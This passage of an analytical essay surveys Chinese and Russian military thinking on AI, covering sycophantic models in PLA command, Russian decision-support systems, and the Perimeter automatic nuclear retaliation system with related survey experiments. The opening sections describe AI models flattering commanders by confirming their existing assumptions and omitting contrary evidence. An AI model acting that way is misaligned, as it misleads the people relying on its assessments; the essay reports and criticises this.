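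That difference matters in a crisis because an opponent's intentions are nearly always ambiguous. A commander who suspects that a rival's exercise is cover for an attack might ask a model for signs of preparation. The model could produce a persuasive list and leave out evidence that the exercise is ordinary. If the commander then asked how to respond to the coming attack, the model's answer would rely on the same assumption. A leader convinced that the rival was bluffing could get equally persuasive reassurance from the same reports.

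The *PLA Daily* article describes this effect as an "information cocoon". In Liu Zhen's summary, sycophantic models distort assessments and omit alternatives, which reinforces the user's prejudices and supports a choice already made. The article raises concerns about command and control, intelligence assessment and war games, and predicts more tactical and strategic miscalculation. Its concern about war games also counts against the "external brain" that Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping proposed, because a sycophantic model might simulate an enemy that loses in the way the planners expect.

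The article proposed a framework that includes institutional safeguards and changes to algorithms, according to AcademicJobs, a careers website. This is more a general direction than a plan. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) had already considered the same problem in more detail. It recommends further training for models, but argues that design alone can never remove sycophancy completely. Armed forces would therefore also need to train users and adopt procedures that limit the harm when a model is still sycophantic.

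Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences similarly told CCTV News that developers can reduce sycophancy but probably cannot eliminate it while training depends on human feedback. He advises users to check a model's claims against several sources before making a decision. Tian, also interviewed by CCTV News, recommends asking questions that don't assume an answer. Both suggestions would be difficult to follow in a headquarters, because checking takes time and a junior officer who writes the question often knows what the commander already believes, which makes it harder to word neutrally.

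### The commander as the safeguard

The *PLA Daily* usually responds to the risks of AI by insisting that human commanders stay in charge. Its New Year's Eve article in 2024, quoted by the Indian news agency PTI, called for AI to remain "a tool guided by human judgment". An article from 3 December 2026 says that algorithms are good at rapid calculation and pattern recognition, while human intelligence lies in understanding complex situations, judging values and taking final responsibility.

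*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) measures how often the newspaper takes this position by searching more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 for certain terms and nearby phrases. Between 2018 and 2025, the yearly number of articles that explicitly left the last word to a human commander grew from 45 to 153. The number about AI in general grew proportionally less, from 967 to 2,513. These counts measure how articles frame the subject and cannot show what officers privately believe. But nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional approval, so Lim treats the repetition as evidence of an institutional commitment.

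This safeguard requires experienced commanders, and Lim points out that China has few left. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Their removal left Xi and Zhang Shengmin at the top, and Zhang is a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. The Royal Australian Air Force, summarising Lim's essay, adds that political pressure distorts the data the PLA's AI depends on. Officers afraid of investigation may report what their superiors want to hear, and a sycophantic model could then make those reports even more agreeable.

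### The doctrine of controlled escalation

These warnings conflict with what Chinese strategists have traditionally believed about crises. According to Bresnick, Chinese military theory treats a crisis as both a danger and a chance to "seize opportunities" and gain an advantage over a competitor. Official PLA guidance from 2013 held that measured escalation can help achieve political aims. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an official text that guides PLA thinking, emphasizes controlling escalation. PLA writers call this "war situation control", and many believe that planning and technology can keep a local war within chosen limits.

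Bresnick notes that Chinese writing on war control has become more cautious in recent years, and that theorists were already less sure they could control nuclear escalation. Other American studies describe China's thinking on the subject as underdeveloped. But Chinese theorists still hold the basic belief that China can manage a conventional crisis and benefit from it.

Using escalation as a tool takes a lot of control. A government that wants to increase pressure by one step must choose an action its opponent will recognise as limited, ensure that its forces do nothing more, and have time to see the reaction before acting again. AI could interfere at each point. An opponent's software might misread the signal, an autonomous unit might exceed its orders, and the other side might respond before leaders had assessed the result of the first action.

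The experts in Bresnick's review therefore challenge the doctrine's most confident claims, which are about controlling conventional conflict. They also think AI makes conventional fighting more likely to turn nuclear. If they are right on both points, Chinese leaders could begin a limited confrontation believing they can control it and end up in the kind of nuclear crisis that their own theorists doubt anyone can manage. In 2024, Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its official approach.

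### How much weight the warnings deserve

Bresnick cautions that none of these academic articles is authoritative PLA guidance. They show that a group of informed people inside or close to the PLA is worried, but not that its commanders are. The group may also be small. RAND's survey of PLA journals from 2024 and 2025 found little about escalation, although most of those journals were technical.

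The *PLA Daily* provides somewhat better evidence of official thinking. In July 2021 it published an article by Xu Lin and two co-authors, cited by Yuan, whose title called AI a key variable for global strategic stability. The later articles on sycophancy and hidden uncertainty show that the PLA lets officers discuss serious weaknesses in its own programme, but they have not led it to slow down. In 2026 the newspaper called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare and urged the PLA to integrate it faster, as Liu Zhen reported after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The simplest explanation is that the leadership knows about the risks and expects human command to contain them.

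Some of the warnings may also repeat American ones. Kwik's paper on sycophantic military AI appeared a year before the *PLA Daily* article. Yuan reports a Chinese concern that neither side can predict the other's AI, citing one Chinese article and one by the American scholar Michael Horowitz. Chinese and American specialists also meet regularly. In *China–US AI Development, Application and Governance* (2026), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy says it has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019.

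Because the articles share sources, 50 of them are not 50 independent judgements. But an officer can believe an argument that began abroad, and opaque models or scarce data would cause similar problems in any armed force. Chinese writers also apply the arguments to Chinese conditions. The sycophancy article dealt with the PLA's growing reliance on automated systems. Chinese state television had just covered the same fault in consumer products, including the case of a man who lost 600 yuan after trusting a model's advice about changing a ticket.

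China also has a diplomatic reason to publicise these risks. When asked in March 2026 about American AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised the unrestricted military use of AI and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. Such statements present China as the responsible power, and articles by scholars who regularly meet foreign officials may serve the same purpose. Zhang Gaosheng's article therefore deserves some caution, as he works for a foreign ministry think tank and wrote for a news site.

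This explanation fits the rest of the literature less well. Most of the writers Bresnick reviewed work for the PLA or the defence industry and published in Chinese academic journals, which few foreign diplomats read. Their doubts about controlling escalation also contradict the confidence expressed in official theory, so they do little to make China look capable of managing crises. The sycophancy article would be an especially odd way to criticise the United States, because it warned Chinese officers that their own software might mislead them.

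## The Russian view of AI as the commander's assistant

Russian officers mostly describe AI in command as a better staff assistant. In their view, it should predict how a battle will develop and suggest what to do, and the commander should decide. Chinese writers say much the same about today's systems, but many expect people and machines to share command in the future, while Russian writers seldom do. The Russian idea is older than current AI and grew out of Soviet attempts to make military decisions by calculation, which began with missiles.

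### Soviet origins

According to Luzin's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, the Soviet Union started developing automated control systems for military tasks in the 1950s, alongside its missile programme. The air force, navy and ground forces got theirs later. Missiles were a natural place to start, because a crew launches one in a fixed series of steps that engineers can time and check for delays. A 1967 article from *Military Thought*, translated in the CIA's *The Use of Mathematical Network Planning Methods in Military Affairs* (1978), represented military planning as a network of linked tasks so that staffs could streamline it and compare alternatives. One of its diagrams showed the launch of a single missile.

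This work was based on cybernetics, which treats machines, living things and organisations as systems that take in information and correct their behaviour. A 1969 General Staff Academy lecture, translated in the CIA's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1976), presented cybernetics as the foundation for automating command. Automation was supposed to make forces readier for combat and save commanders work.

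Also in 1969, the Soviet defence ministry published *Cybernetics and Warfare* by Viktor Bokarev, a colonel and engineer who explored how to model the human mind. He concluded that artificial reasoning would one day be possible, despite many obstacles. This account comes from a reader's summary, on the study site Knowt, of a survey of Russian writing by the researcher Oleg Shakirov. The summary is weaker evidence than the survey itself.

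The Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, later included an entry on AI in their encyclopedia. Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, quotes its definition of AI as models, systems and devices that imitate human perception and reasoning in military affairs. The entry lists decision-support systems, expert systems and missile guidance as the main uses, so even a program that applies rules written decades ago counts as AI.

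Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general who once headed the defence ministry's 46th research institute, thinks the term AI is used too loosely. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews a *Military Thought* article from the same year in which he complained that it had become fashionable to call simply programmed equipment AI. He argued that a system counts as AI only if it can learn, adapt, and make decisions from incomplete and varied information while the situation changes. By that definition, a heavily automated Russian headquarters might contain no AI.

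### The "intelligent component"

Russia has been working on an automated command and control system (ACCS) since the early 2000s, but it is still far from complete. The system is meant to link sensors, headquarters and weapons digitally at every level. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, uses Russian military publications to reconstruct how AI is meant to fit into the ACCS, as an "intelligent component" added to the existing flow of data and orders.

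The component would start with the data already moving through the ACCS, such as sensor readings, alerts and combat documents. Neural networks would recognise objects in images, radar returns and underwater sound. The component would then forecast the course of the fighting, including how far and fast troops would advance and how many they would lose. From these forecasts it would develop courses of action for both sides and recommend the more rational options. The commander would choose one and be responsible for the result.

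*Cybernetic Aspects of Information Support for Decision-Making* (Kezhaev, 2025), by a researcher at the Mozhaisky Military Space Academy, models decisions in fast-moving combat with a traditional minimax criterion. This rule compares the worst result each plan could produce and selects the plan whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a force attacking in the north would lose 10 per cent of its strength if the enemy stayed put and 40 per cent if the enemy counterattacked, while one attacking in the south would lose 20 or 25 per cent. The rule selects the south. A commander who thought a counterattack very unlikely might reasonably choose the north. Whoever chooses the rule therefore decides how cautious the recommendation will be.

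According to an analysis cited by CSIS, commanders spent more than 55 per cent of the time it took to plan and carry out a mission on drafting, presenting and approving documents. Software that could read and write staff papers would free much of that time, but Russian specialists consider their military text analysis experimental and far behind their image recognition.

Russian authors want forecasts for much larger decisions too. Burenok lists predicting the political-military situation and an adversary's likely actions among AI's military uses. The head of the General Staff Academy, Colonel General Zarudnitsky, whom Fink also quotes, wrote of using AI for everything from managing weapons to "strategic forecasting and decision-making". Such forecasts could reach a president in a nuclear crisis, although staffs would have few past cases to check them against.

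The programme has strong political support. In June 2026 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that the armed forces were actively introducing AI and robotic systems, according to *Argumenty i Fakty* (2026). His deputy Dmitry Shcherbinin told *Kommersant* (2026) in November that AI had already become a factor in military superiority.

### Why the commander keeps the decision

Burenok thinks algorithms are easier to write for weapons than for command, because a weapon has a narrower task. Situations in war do not repeat, so nobody can write algorithms to cover every case. For now, he concludes, automation can only prepare information for a commander. Before AI could do more, developers would have to represent many kinds of human reasoning in software and enable that software to understand informal orders given in life-threatening situations.

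Other Russian military researchers argue that neural networks will miss the inventive and risky decisions that people sometimes make under great stress (Bendett, 2023, *Russian military debates AI development and use*). They reason that a network's solutions will stay within the limits of the sample it learns from, and that a military network's sample contains only what experts know and what official documents and manuals describe. The researchers call the human being the "biological prototype" of a neural network, trained by a lifetime of experience that no program could hold.

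This is a good argument against software that imitates manuals, but a program can also generate its own experience. AlphaGo, the program whose victory started the Chinese debate, improved by playing against itself and made moves that expert players did not expect. War has no complete rulebook like that of Go, so a military program would have to practise in simulations and would learn the errors in them. That is a serious problem, but it has little to do with creativity. The argument also predates today's language models, which learn from far more than manuals. Bendett noted in May 2023 that Russian military academics had published little about generative AI. Creativity is also not always an advantage, since risky improvisation by a commander is one of the dangers in a nuclear crisis.

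Burenok's final warning is that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path" whose consequences nobody fully understands. Russian doctrine also gives commanders formal responsibility for their decisions. More capable AI would remove neither that risk nor the commander's responsibility. According to Bendett, the one public defence ministry document that deals with AI across the armed forces, released in March 2023, requires human control over many aspects of its use.

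Some Russians expect AI to become more than the commander's assistant. Bendett describes researchers who regard setting goals as a human task today but think people could hand over more functions as AI systems grow. Some experts believe the armed forces ultimately intend to have machines make the decisions. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian counterpart to the American military research agency DARPA, predicted that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they would act faster and more accurately. These predictions are about combat, not orders to use nuclear weapons.

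Commanders could also end up making decisions in name only. Luzin warns that officers may follow the software's recommendations mechanically to avoid responsibility, and says Russian military theorists know about this danger. Other officers may ignore the software because they think its designers do not understand war. Luzin expects distrust within the military hierarchy to affect how Russia uses AI, and fears that a unified system would push information and responsibility upwards until the centre is overloaded. In autumn 2020 the national command centre in Moscow directly managed the movement of peacekeepers from their base in the Volga region to an airfield.

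Stefanovich has a similar worry about nuclear forces, where people would still make the decisions but might base their views entirely on a machine's conclusions. He adds that this would make hostile interference with the machine's data more serious.

### Missile engineers and stability scholars

Shakirov's survey *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023) covers two groups of authors. One group writes in military journals about the technical side of managing nuclear forces, early warning and command, while the other writes in international-relations journals about arms control and strategic stability. Shakirov found that the two groups "only occasionally overlap", and that Russians lack a common vocabulary for AI even among themselves.

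Much of the engineers' work is about routine tasks. In 2015, four authors proposed an automated supply system for mobile missile units. According to the Knowt notes, they estimated that it would process information 2.8 times faster, make decisions 1.3 times faster and double the chance of getting an order through under nuclear attack or jamming. Decisions presumably sped up less than data processing because people would still have to make them. In 2018, another team presented a neural network for predicting how long missile-system components would last. According to Stefanovich, the team tested it on air-conditioning equipment. Stefanovich thinks such forecasts could be very useful because Russia keeps extending the service life of old missiles.

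Maintenance software could still influence a nuclear decision. If its forecasts help leaders estimate how many missiles are ready, an estimate that is wrongly low could make them fear losing their ability to retaliate in a crisis. Shakirov recommends that governments study how AI in auxiliary systems might affect functions critical to nuclear command.

Some military authors write about command directly. In 2021 Matvienko and Uvarov listed eight groups of tasks for AI in the Missile Forces, including decision support for combat as well as guarding launchers and managing communications. Stefanovich expects AI to help the warning system assess the size, source and possible purpose of an attack. AI could also help commanders move forces out of danger and plan retaliation.

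The people who build and run the warning system want officers to make the final judgement. According to the Knowt notes, Yury Anoshko, who heads a company in the field, accepts AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults at radar stations. But he wants decisions based on warning data left to people, because a software error could have irreversible consequences, and he cites the film *Terminator* as a warning. Shakirov also quotes an account of a launch that the notes identify as North Korean and date to March 2022. The equipment detected the launch, but the staff analysed the missile's flight before deciding whether the detection was valid.

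Officers play a larger role in that account than in Ryabikhin's description of the warning system, whose designers trusted the algorithm more than the operator. Tracking a missile is a narrow task that changes little from one launch to the next, so Burenok's reasoning may explain why engineers would trust software more for missile warning than for battle.

In the Knowt notes, Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Missile Forces, calls the system that delivers nuclear combat orders "automated" because it needs human input, whereas an "automatic" system would act by itself. He also rejects the idea that better AI will replace the crews on duty. Igor Fazletdinov, a Russian military scholar, similarly thinks that people should remain involved in controlling nuclear weapons, however advanced AI becomes.

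International-relations scholars pay more attention to how AI might affect the balance between nuclear powers. Karasev (2020) wrote that many experts wanted to include AI and other information technologies in their thinking about strategic stability while arms control was in crisis. Vadim Kozyulin argued in 2018 that AI could blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, with nuclear weapons taking on tactical missions and conventional weapons taking on strategic ones. Others worry that swarms of American cruise missiles could use AI to coordinate a very low-altitude attack on Russia's nuclear forces.

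Researchers at the defence ministry sometimes discuss these wider effects. Protasov and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. AI could make deterrence so reliable that strategic stability becomes absolute, or it could create an illusion of assured superiority that makes unintended escalation more likely. The second outcome resembles the Chinese concern about commanders who think they see the whole battlefield.

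The separation between engineers and international-relations scholars makes it harder to study how a crisis would unfold. If low-flying missiles approached a Russian base, the outcome would depend partly on how the warning software classified them and partly on what leaders thought the attacker intended. Engineers are better placed to predict the software's classification and scholars to predict the leaders' interpretation, but estimating the danger requires both.

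Recent Russian publications cover military AI in general more than its use in nuclear command. Zatsarinny, in *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security*, reviewed global trends, focusing on American policy, and discussed how to train specialists. In TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (December 2025), the new technology Karakayev described for the Missile Forces was drones. The force had more than doubled its drone fleet in a year and planned to add models for support, reconnaissance and strikes. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, returned to the international side of the subject. The American analyst Bendett (2024), in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, thought Russia likely to apply AI in the command of its nuclear forces, but his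 forecast doesn't show that it has done so.

### Chinese and Russian expectations compared

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares what Chinese and Russian authors wrote about military AI between January 2014 and October 2024. The Russian material came mainly from a database of military and security periodicals, along with foreign-policy journals, official documents and news reports. The Chinese material included academic books and articles, and commentary from military magazines and newspapers, especially the *PLA Daily*. The researchers coded references to AI, grouped them into themes and condensed the themes into each country's "core assumptions" about war. They found seven for Russia and six for China, arranged here by subject.

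| Subject | Russian assumptions | Chinese assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI makes command and control more "intellectual" | AI transforms the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons |
| Weapons | Robots spread through warfare | Unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons do more of the fighting |
| Information | Information superiority is central to success | The contest moves into the mind, and "supremacy of intelligence" becomes the goal |
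| Military power | AI brings a revolutionary change in its quality | AI changes its nature and how states use it |
| Other | AI can offset a stronger rival's advantages; AI affects strategic stability and deterrence; great-power sovereignty depends on information technology | Armed forces reorganise around people and machines; war extends into economic, cyber and psychological pressure |

Chinese and Russian authors expect AI to give an advantage to whoever masters it first. They compare their countries' capabilities with American command networks and fear falling behind the United States. They also expect autonomous weapons to do some things better than people.

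Russian and Chinese authors disagree most clearly about command. Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian authors give AI a supporting role and do not usually endorse merging human and machine decision-making. Chinese authors commonly expect a "hybrid intelligence" of commanders and AI. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng go furthest, forecasting three phases. In the first, which peaks by 2030, AI handles routine work such as intelligence analysis. In the second, autonomous drones increasingly operate outside human control from around the 2050s. In the distant third phase, artificial general intelligence commands entire formations and decides for itself how to conduct operations.

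This disagreement is more about the long-term future than about present policy, because the *PLA Daily* also insists that human commanders have the last word. Some Russian authors in the study claim that AI can make decisions under great uncertainty, and others expect advanced robots to choose and attack targets independently. Russian authors are therefore more cautious about replacing commanders than about autonomous weapons.

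The study does not report how many authors held each assumption, so a few productive writers may have strongly influenced the results. Differences between the sources may also exaggerate the contrast, because an author has more room to speculate about the distant future in a book than in a journal article about equipment. The material ends in October 2024, before much of the recent work on language models in command.

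Chinese authors often see AI as a chance to overtake the United States, while Russian authors tend to see it as a threat. In 2018, Pang Hongliang of China's National Defense University suggested that robotic forces would make escalation easier to manage, but most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's review later concluded the opposite. Russian authors worry that AI could let an enemy destroy Russia's leadership or disarm its nuclear forces in a first strike. A Russian president who shared that fear might distrust a reassuring assessment in a crisis, even one written without AI.

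## The argument for automatic nuclear retaliation

Soviet planners also feared that a first strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order a response. Perimeter, a system meant to pass on a launch order in that case, was part of their solution. Popular accounts often confuse Perimeter with a machine that would fire Russia's missiles by itself, which the Soviet military also considered. A serious argument for such a machine is that leaders who are certain of retaliation have less reason to fire in a hurry. More recently, researchers have studied whether a government could use such a machine for blackmail.

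### How Perimeter works

Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher on Russian nuclear forces, explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that around 1970 a Soviet commission recommended planning to absorb an attack and then retaliate. This plan required missiles and command links that could survive the attack.

In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for an order. They first held a conference call, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The preliminary command did not launch any weapons, so leaders could send it in response to a warning that might be false. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions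 on Soviet territory. Any surviving leaders could order retaliation or decide against it, and they might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

The preliminary command also gave at least one reserve command post the authority to order a launch if the leaders could not. The post first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff. It could then use Perimeter's command missiles. In flight, these broadcast the launch order by radio directly to missile silos. Ryabikhin adds that the order can also reach submarines.

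Perimeter in the narrow sense is therefore a way of sending an order. "Dead Hand" is a looser name that some writers use for the whole procedure and others for a version with no human in it. In Podvig's account, people act at two points, first when the leaders send the preliminary command and again when a crew at the reserve post decides whether to launch. Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the crew has. If its orders are to launch whenever the conditions hold, the crew exercises little more judgement than a machine would.

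### What Soviet insiders said about full automation

The most direct testimony comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former Soviet officials after the Cold War, recorded in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that Russia had an automatic system triggered by a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure. He said it would launch the command missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and nuclear command centre were gone. When the interviewer asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was switched off and that Russia would activate it only in a crisis.

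Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, contradicted this. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. The head of his institute and the Party secretary in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself, and the trigger "was never realized". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that a third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had judged such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. But several other officials said the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger.

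The interviewers wrote up the conversations with Korobushin and Surikov from notes, and both men were recalling secret work from years before. The Soviet documents that Podvig cites are better evidence. They describe a 1980s proposal to switch on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and tell the adversary about it. The leadership did not adopt the proposal, and the system never operated in that mode. The witnesses may disagree because some had in mind the command missiles and sensors, which could exist without an automatic trigger.

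The designers of the wider command system were also more cautious than the legend implies. They required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but nobody could test whether the finished system met this requirement.

### Why certain retaliation could calm a crisis

Suppose a leader receives a warning of attack and believes it is real with probability *p*. If the leader waits, the country may lose its ability to respond, so let *s* be the chance that it would still retaliate. If the attack is real, firing at once raises the chance of retaliation from *s* to roughly 1. Firing has no benefit if the warning is false, so the gain is *p* × (1 − *s*). The risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake is 1 − *p*.

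With an even chance that the warning is real and a 30 per cent chance of retaliating after a delay, the gain is 0.35. If a reserve command system raises that chance to 90 per cent, the gain falls to 0.05, while the risk of a mistaken war stays at 0.5. A leader who is certain of retaliation gains nothing by firing on a warning, however convincing it looks. (This assumes that the purpose is to punish the attacker. A government that hopes to destroy the attacker's remaining missiles still has a reason to hurry.)

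An attacker may be tempted to kill a country's leaders if doing so would prevent nuclear retaliation. But if the country's missiles would launch automatically, the attacker would suffer the same retaliation and would also have killed the people who could have agreed to end the war.

Soviet planners seem to have accepted much of this reasoning. According to Podvig, they assumed in one document that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Strategic forces built to retaliate on that scale were under no pressure to launch before an attack destroyed them. In this sense Perimeter could make a crisis more stable. Podvig regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of any nuclear force.

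However, most of this benefit comes from a command system that can survive an attack, which does not require automation. Reserve posts, command missiles and officers with authority to act all raise *s* while people still decide. A fully automatic trigger helps further only if no crew survives or if the crew might refuse to launch. A crew might well refuse, since retaliation cannot save a country that has already been destroyed. But the same reluctance could stop a launch based on a mistake. The case for removing the crew is therefore stronger for a government that worries more about refusal than about a mistaken launch.

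Some American writers think the United States should build a system for automatic nuclear retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that it might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They reasoned that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time that a first strike could disable American command before the President could respond. Very few scholars agree with them.

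### Automation as a way to threaten

Perimeter was meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider a more aggressive use of automatic launch. Russia might invade a NATO member such as Estonia and announce that a computer would launch a nuclear weapon if the alliance intervened.

Such threats are usually hard to believe, because a leader who carried one out against a nuclear-armed alliance would invite destruction. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Leaders can imitate this by making public threats, raising the alert level of their forces or giving officers authority to launch, but a person must still choose to fire. An automatic system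 could remove that choice, and the prospect of retaliation would not stop it from firing unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes in detail the three survey experiments behind the article. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. The second version added an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries, with Putin making the final decision. In the third, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

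The first experiment surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023. All read the vague threat, then about half read one explicit threat and half read the other. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 adults and used a milder description that no longer said a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of the British Parliament (MPs), who read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order.

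Making the threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague threat, and 56 per cent thought so if it ignored the explicit one. Support for defying Russia with missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automating the threat had a less consistent additional effect. The table compares the automatic threat with the explicit threat that Putin controlled.

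| Sample | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Opposition to defying Russia | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% "strongly opposed", against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher by 0.18 on a seven-point scale | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

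The MPs' answers matter most because politicians would make the decision. Automation made MPs about nine percentage points less likely to support defying Russia but, puzzlingly, did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when dealing with a computer that nobody can bargain with. Backing down might also have seemed easier to explain to voters. The experiments did not test either explanation.

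The August 2026 article reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That fits the first public sample well, but the credibility claim does not hold for the MPs. In their longer paper, the two researchers acknowledge that this result makes the incentive to automate "somewhat limited". The survey also favoured automation, because respondents knew for certain that the system was on. A real government would have to judge whether Moscow was bluffing, and its members would have more at stake than the respondents did.

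Compared with the vague threat, explicit threats also made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not add significantly to these effects. Opinion may already have been too hostile to shift much further, but the finding is still worrying because a government prepared to make an open nuclear threat might lose little more public goodwill by automating it.

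### Secrecy

David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Cold War arms race, thought the Soviet Union made a dangerous mistake by keeping its automatic system, Perimeter, secret. In remarks reproduced by Daily Kos (2009), an American political website, he argued that guaranteed retaliation could deter the United States only if Americans knew about it.

The objection is strong against the claim that Perimeter deters attacks on the leadership, because a secret system can't deter an attacker. But such a system can still reassure the leaders who own it, and the argument that they need not fire on an uncertain warning depends only on their own confidence in it.

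Telling the adversary might not have worked either. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. A claim that an automatic system was now switched on would have been even harder to check, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about whether a system is on could weaken its effect. According to Ryabikhin, the missile commander Karakayev confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Its exact launch conditions remain secret.

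### False triggers

A machine's conditions for launching could also be met when no attack had taken place. RAND lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main ways an unintended nuclear conflict might begin, along with a false alarm from early warning and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. RAND says the system can launch without oversight from national leaders. In Podvig's account this is true of the reserve post, but it does not mean that no human is involved.

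Defenders can reply that several things would have to go wrong together before a mistaken launch. The leaders must have sent the preliminary command, sensors must report nuclear explosions, and the reserve post must have lost contact with Moscow. Explosions are also much harder to misidentify than the satellite signals behind many false alarms. If the failures were independent, the chance of them all happening at once would be tiny.

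The conditions for automatic retaliation may not be independent in a crisis. Leaders would activate the system when they already expected an attack, and conventional strikes or cyberattacks could cut the links to Moscow at the same time. A single accidental nuclear explosion might then provide the remaining evidence needed to trigger retaliation. Soviet leaders could have decided to overlook one explosion, but an automatic system could do so only if its designers had foreseen the case and chosen a suitable threshold.

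Software could also influence the decision to activate an automatic retaliation system. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly information that fitted their belief that the United States was aggressive. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher readiness during a NATO exercise. A modern model given similarly biased data could cause leaders to activate an automatic system too early, even if the system itself worked perfectly.

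### The missing way out

With ordinary nuclear forces, leaders can change their minds until the missiles launch. With a fully automatic system, their last chance is when they activate it, which may be before any fighting has begun. After that, an opponent who triggered it by mistake, or whose local commander disobeyed orders, would have no time to explain.

An override is the obvious remedy, but it weakens the threat because NATO can still hope that Putin will switch the machine off. The surveys offer tentative evidence of this trade-off. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer would have the final decision, automation no longer made a statistically significant difference to the public's willingness to back down. The two experiments used different participants, so the wording may not be the only reason for the change.

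The trade-off is less severe for a system that acts only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Its supporters can argue that nobody is left to bargain with and that the time for restraint has passed. But a reserve post can detect only that it has lost contact with the leaders, who might be alive in another bunker, trying to arrange a ceasefire over a different line. An officer who suspected this could wait a few minutes longer, while an automatic trigger would need instructions for a situation its designers might not have imagined.

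### The bunker in the Urals

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) brought Perimeter back into the news in September 2026. The Danish outlet had searched millions of Russian military procurement documents with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group in exile. The main finding, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), is that Russia has greatly expanded and modernised a secret command centre inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026) reports that large quantities of building material went to the site between 2018 and 2024. The newspaper quotes one analyst who sees the work as a response to growing American capabilities and another who points to American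 use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, argues that the word "reactivated" is misleading because Russia never switched the Dead Hand system off. He sees no evidence that the basic principles of Russian command and control have changed, and he regards a better-protected command post as ordinary upkeep, not a sign of paranoia in Moscow.

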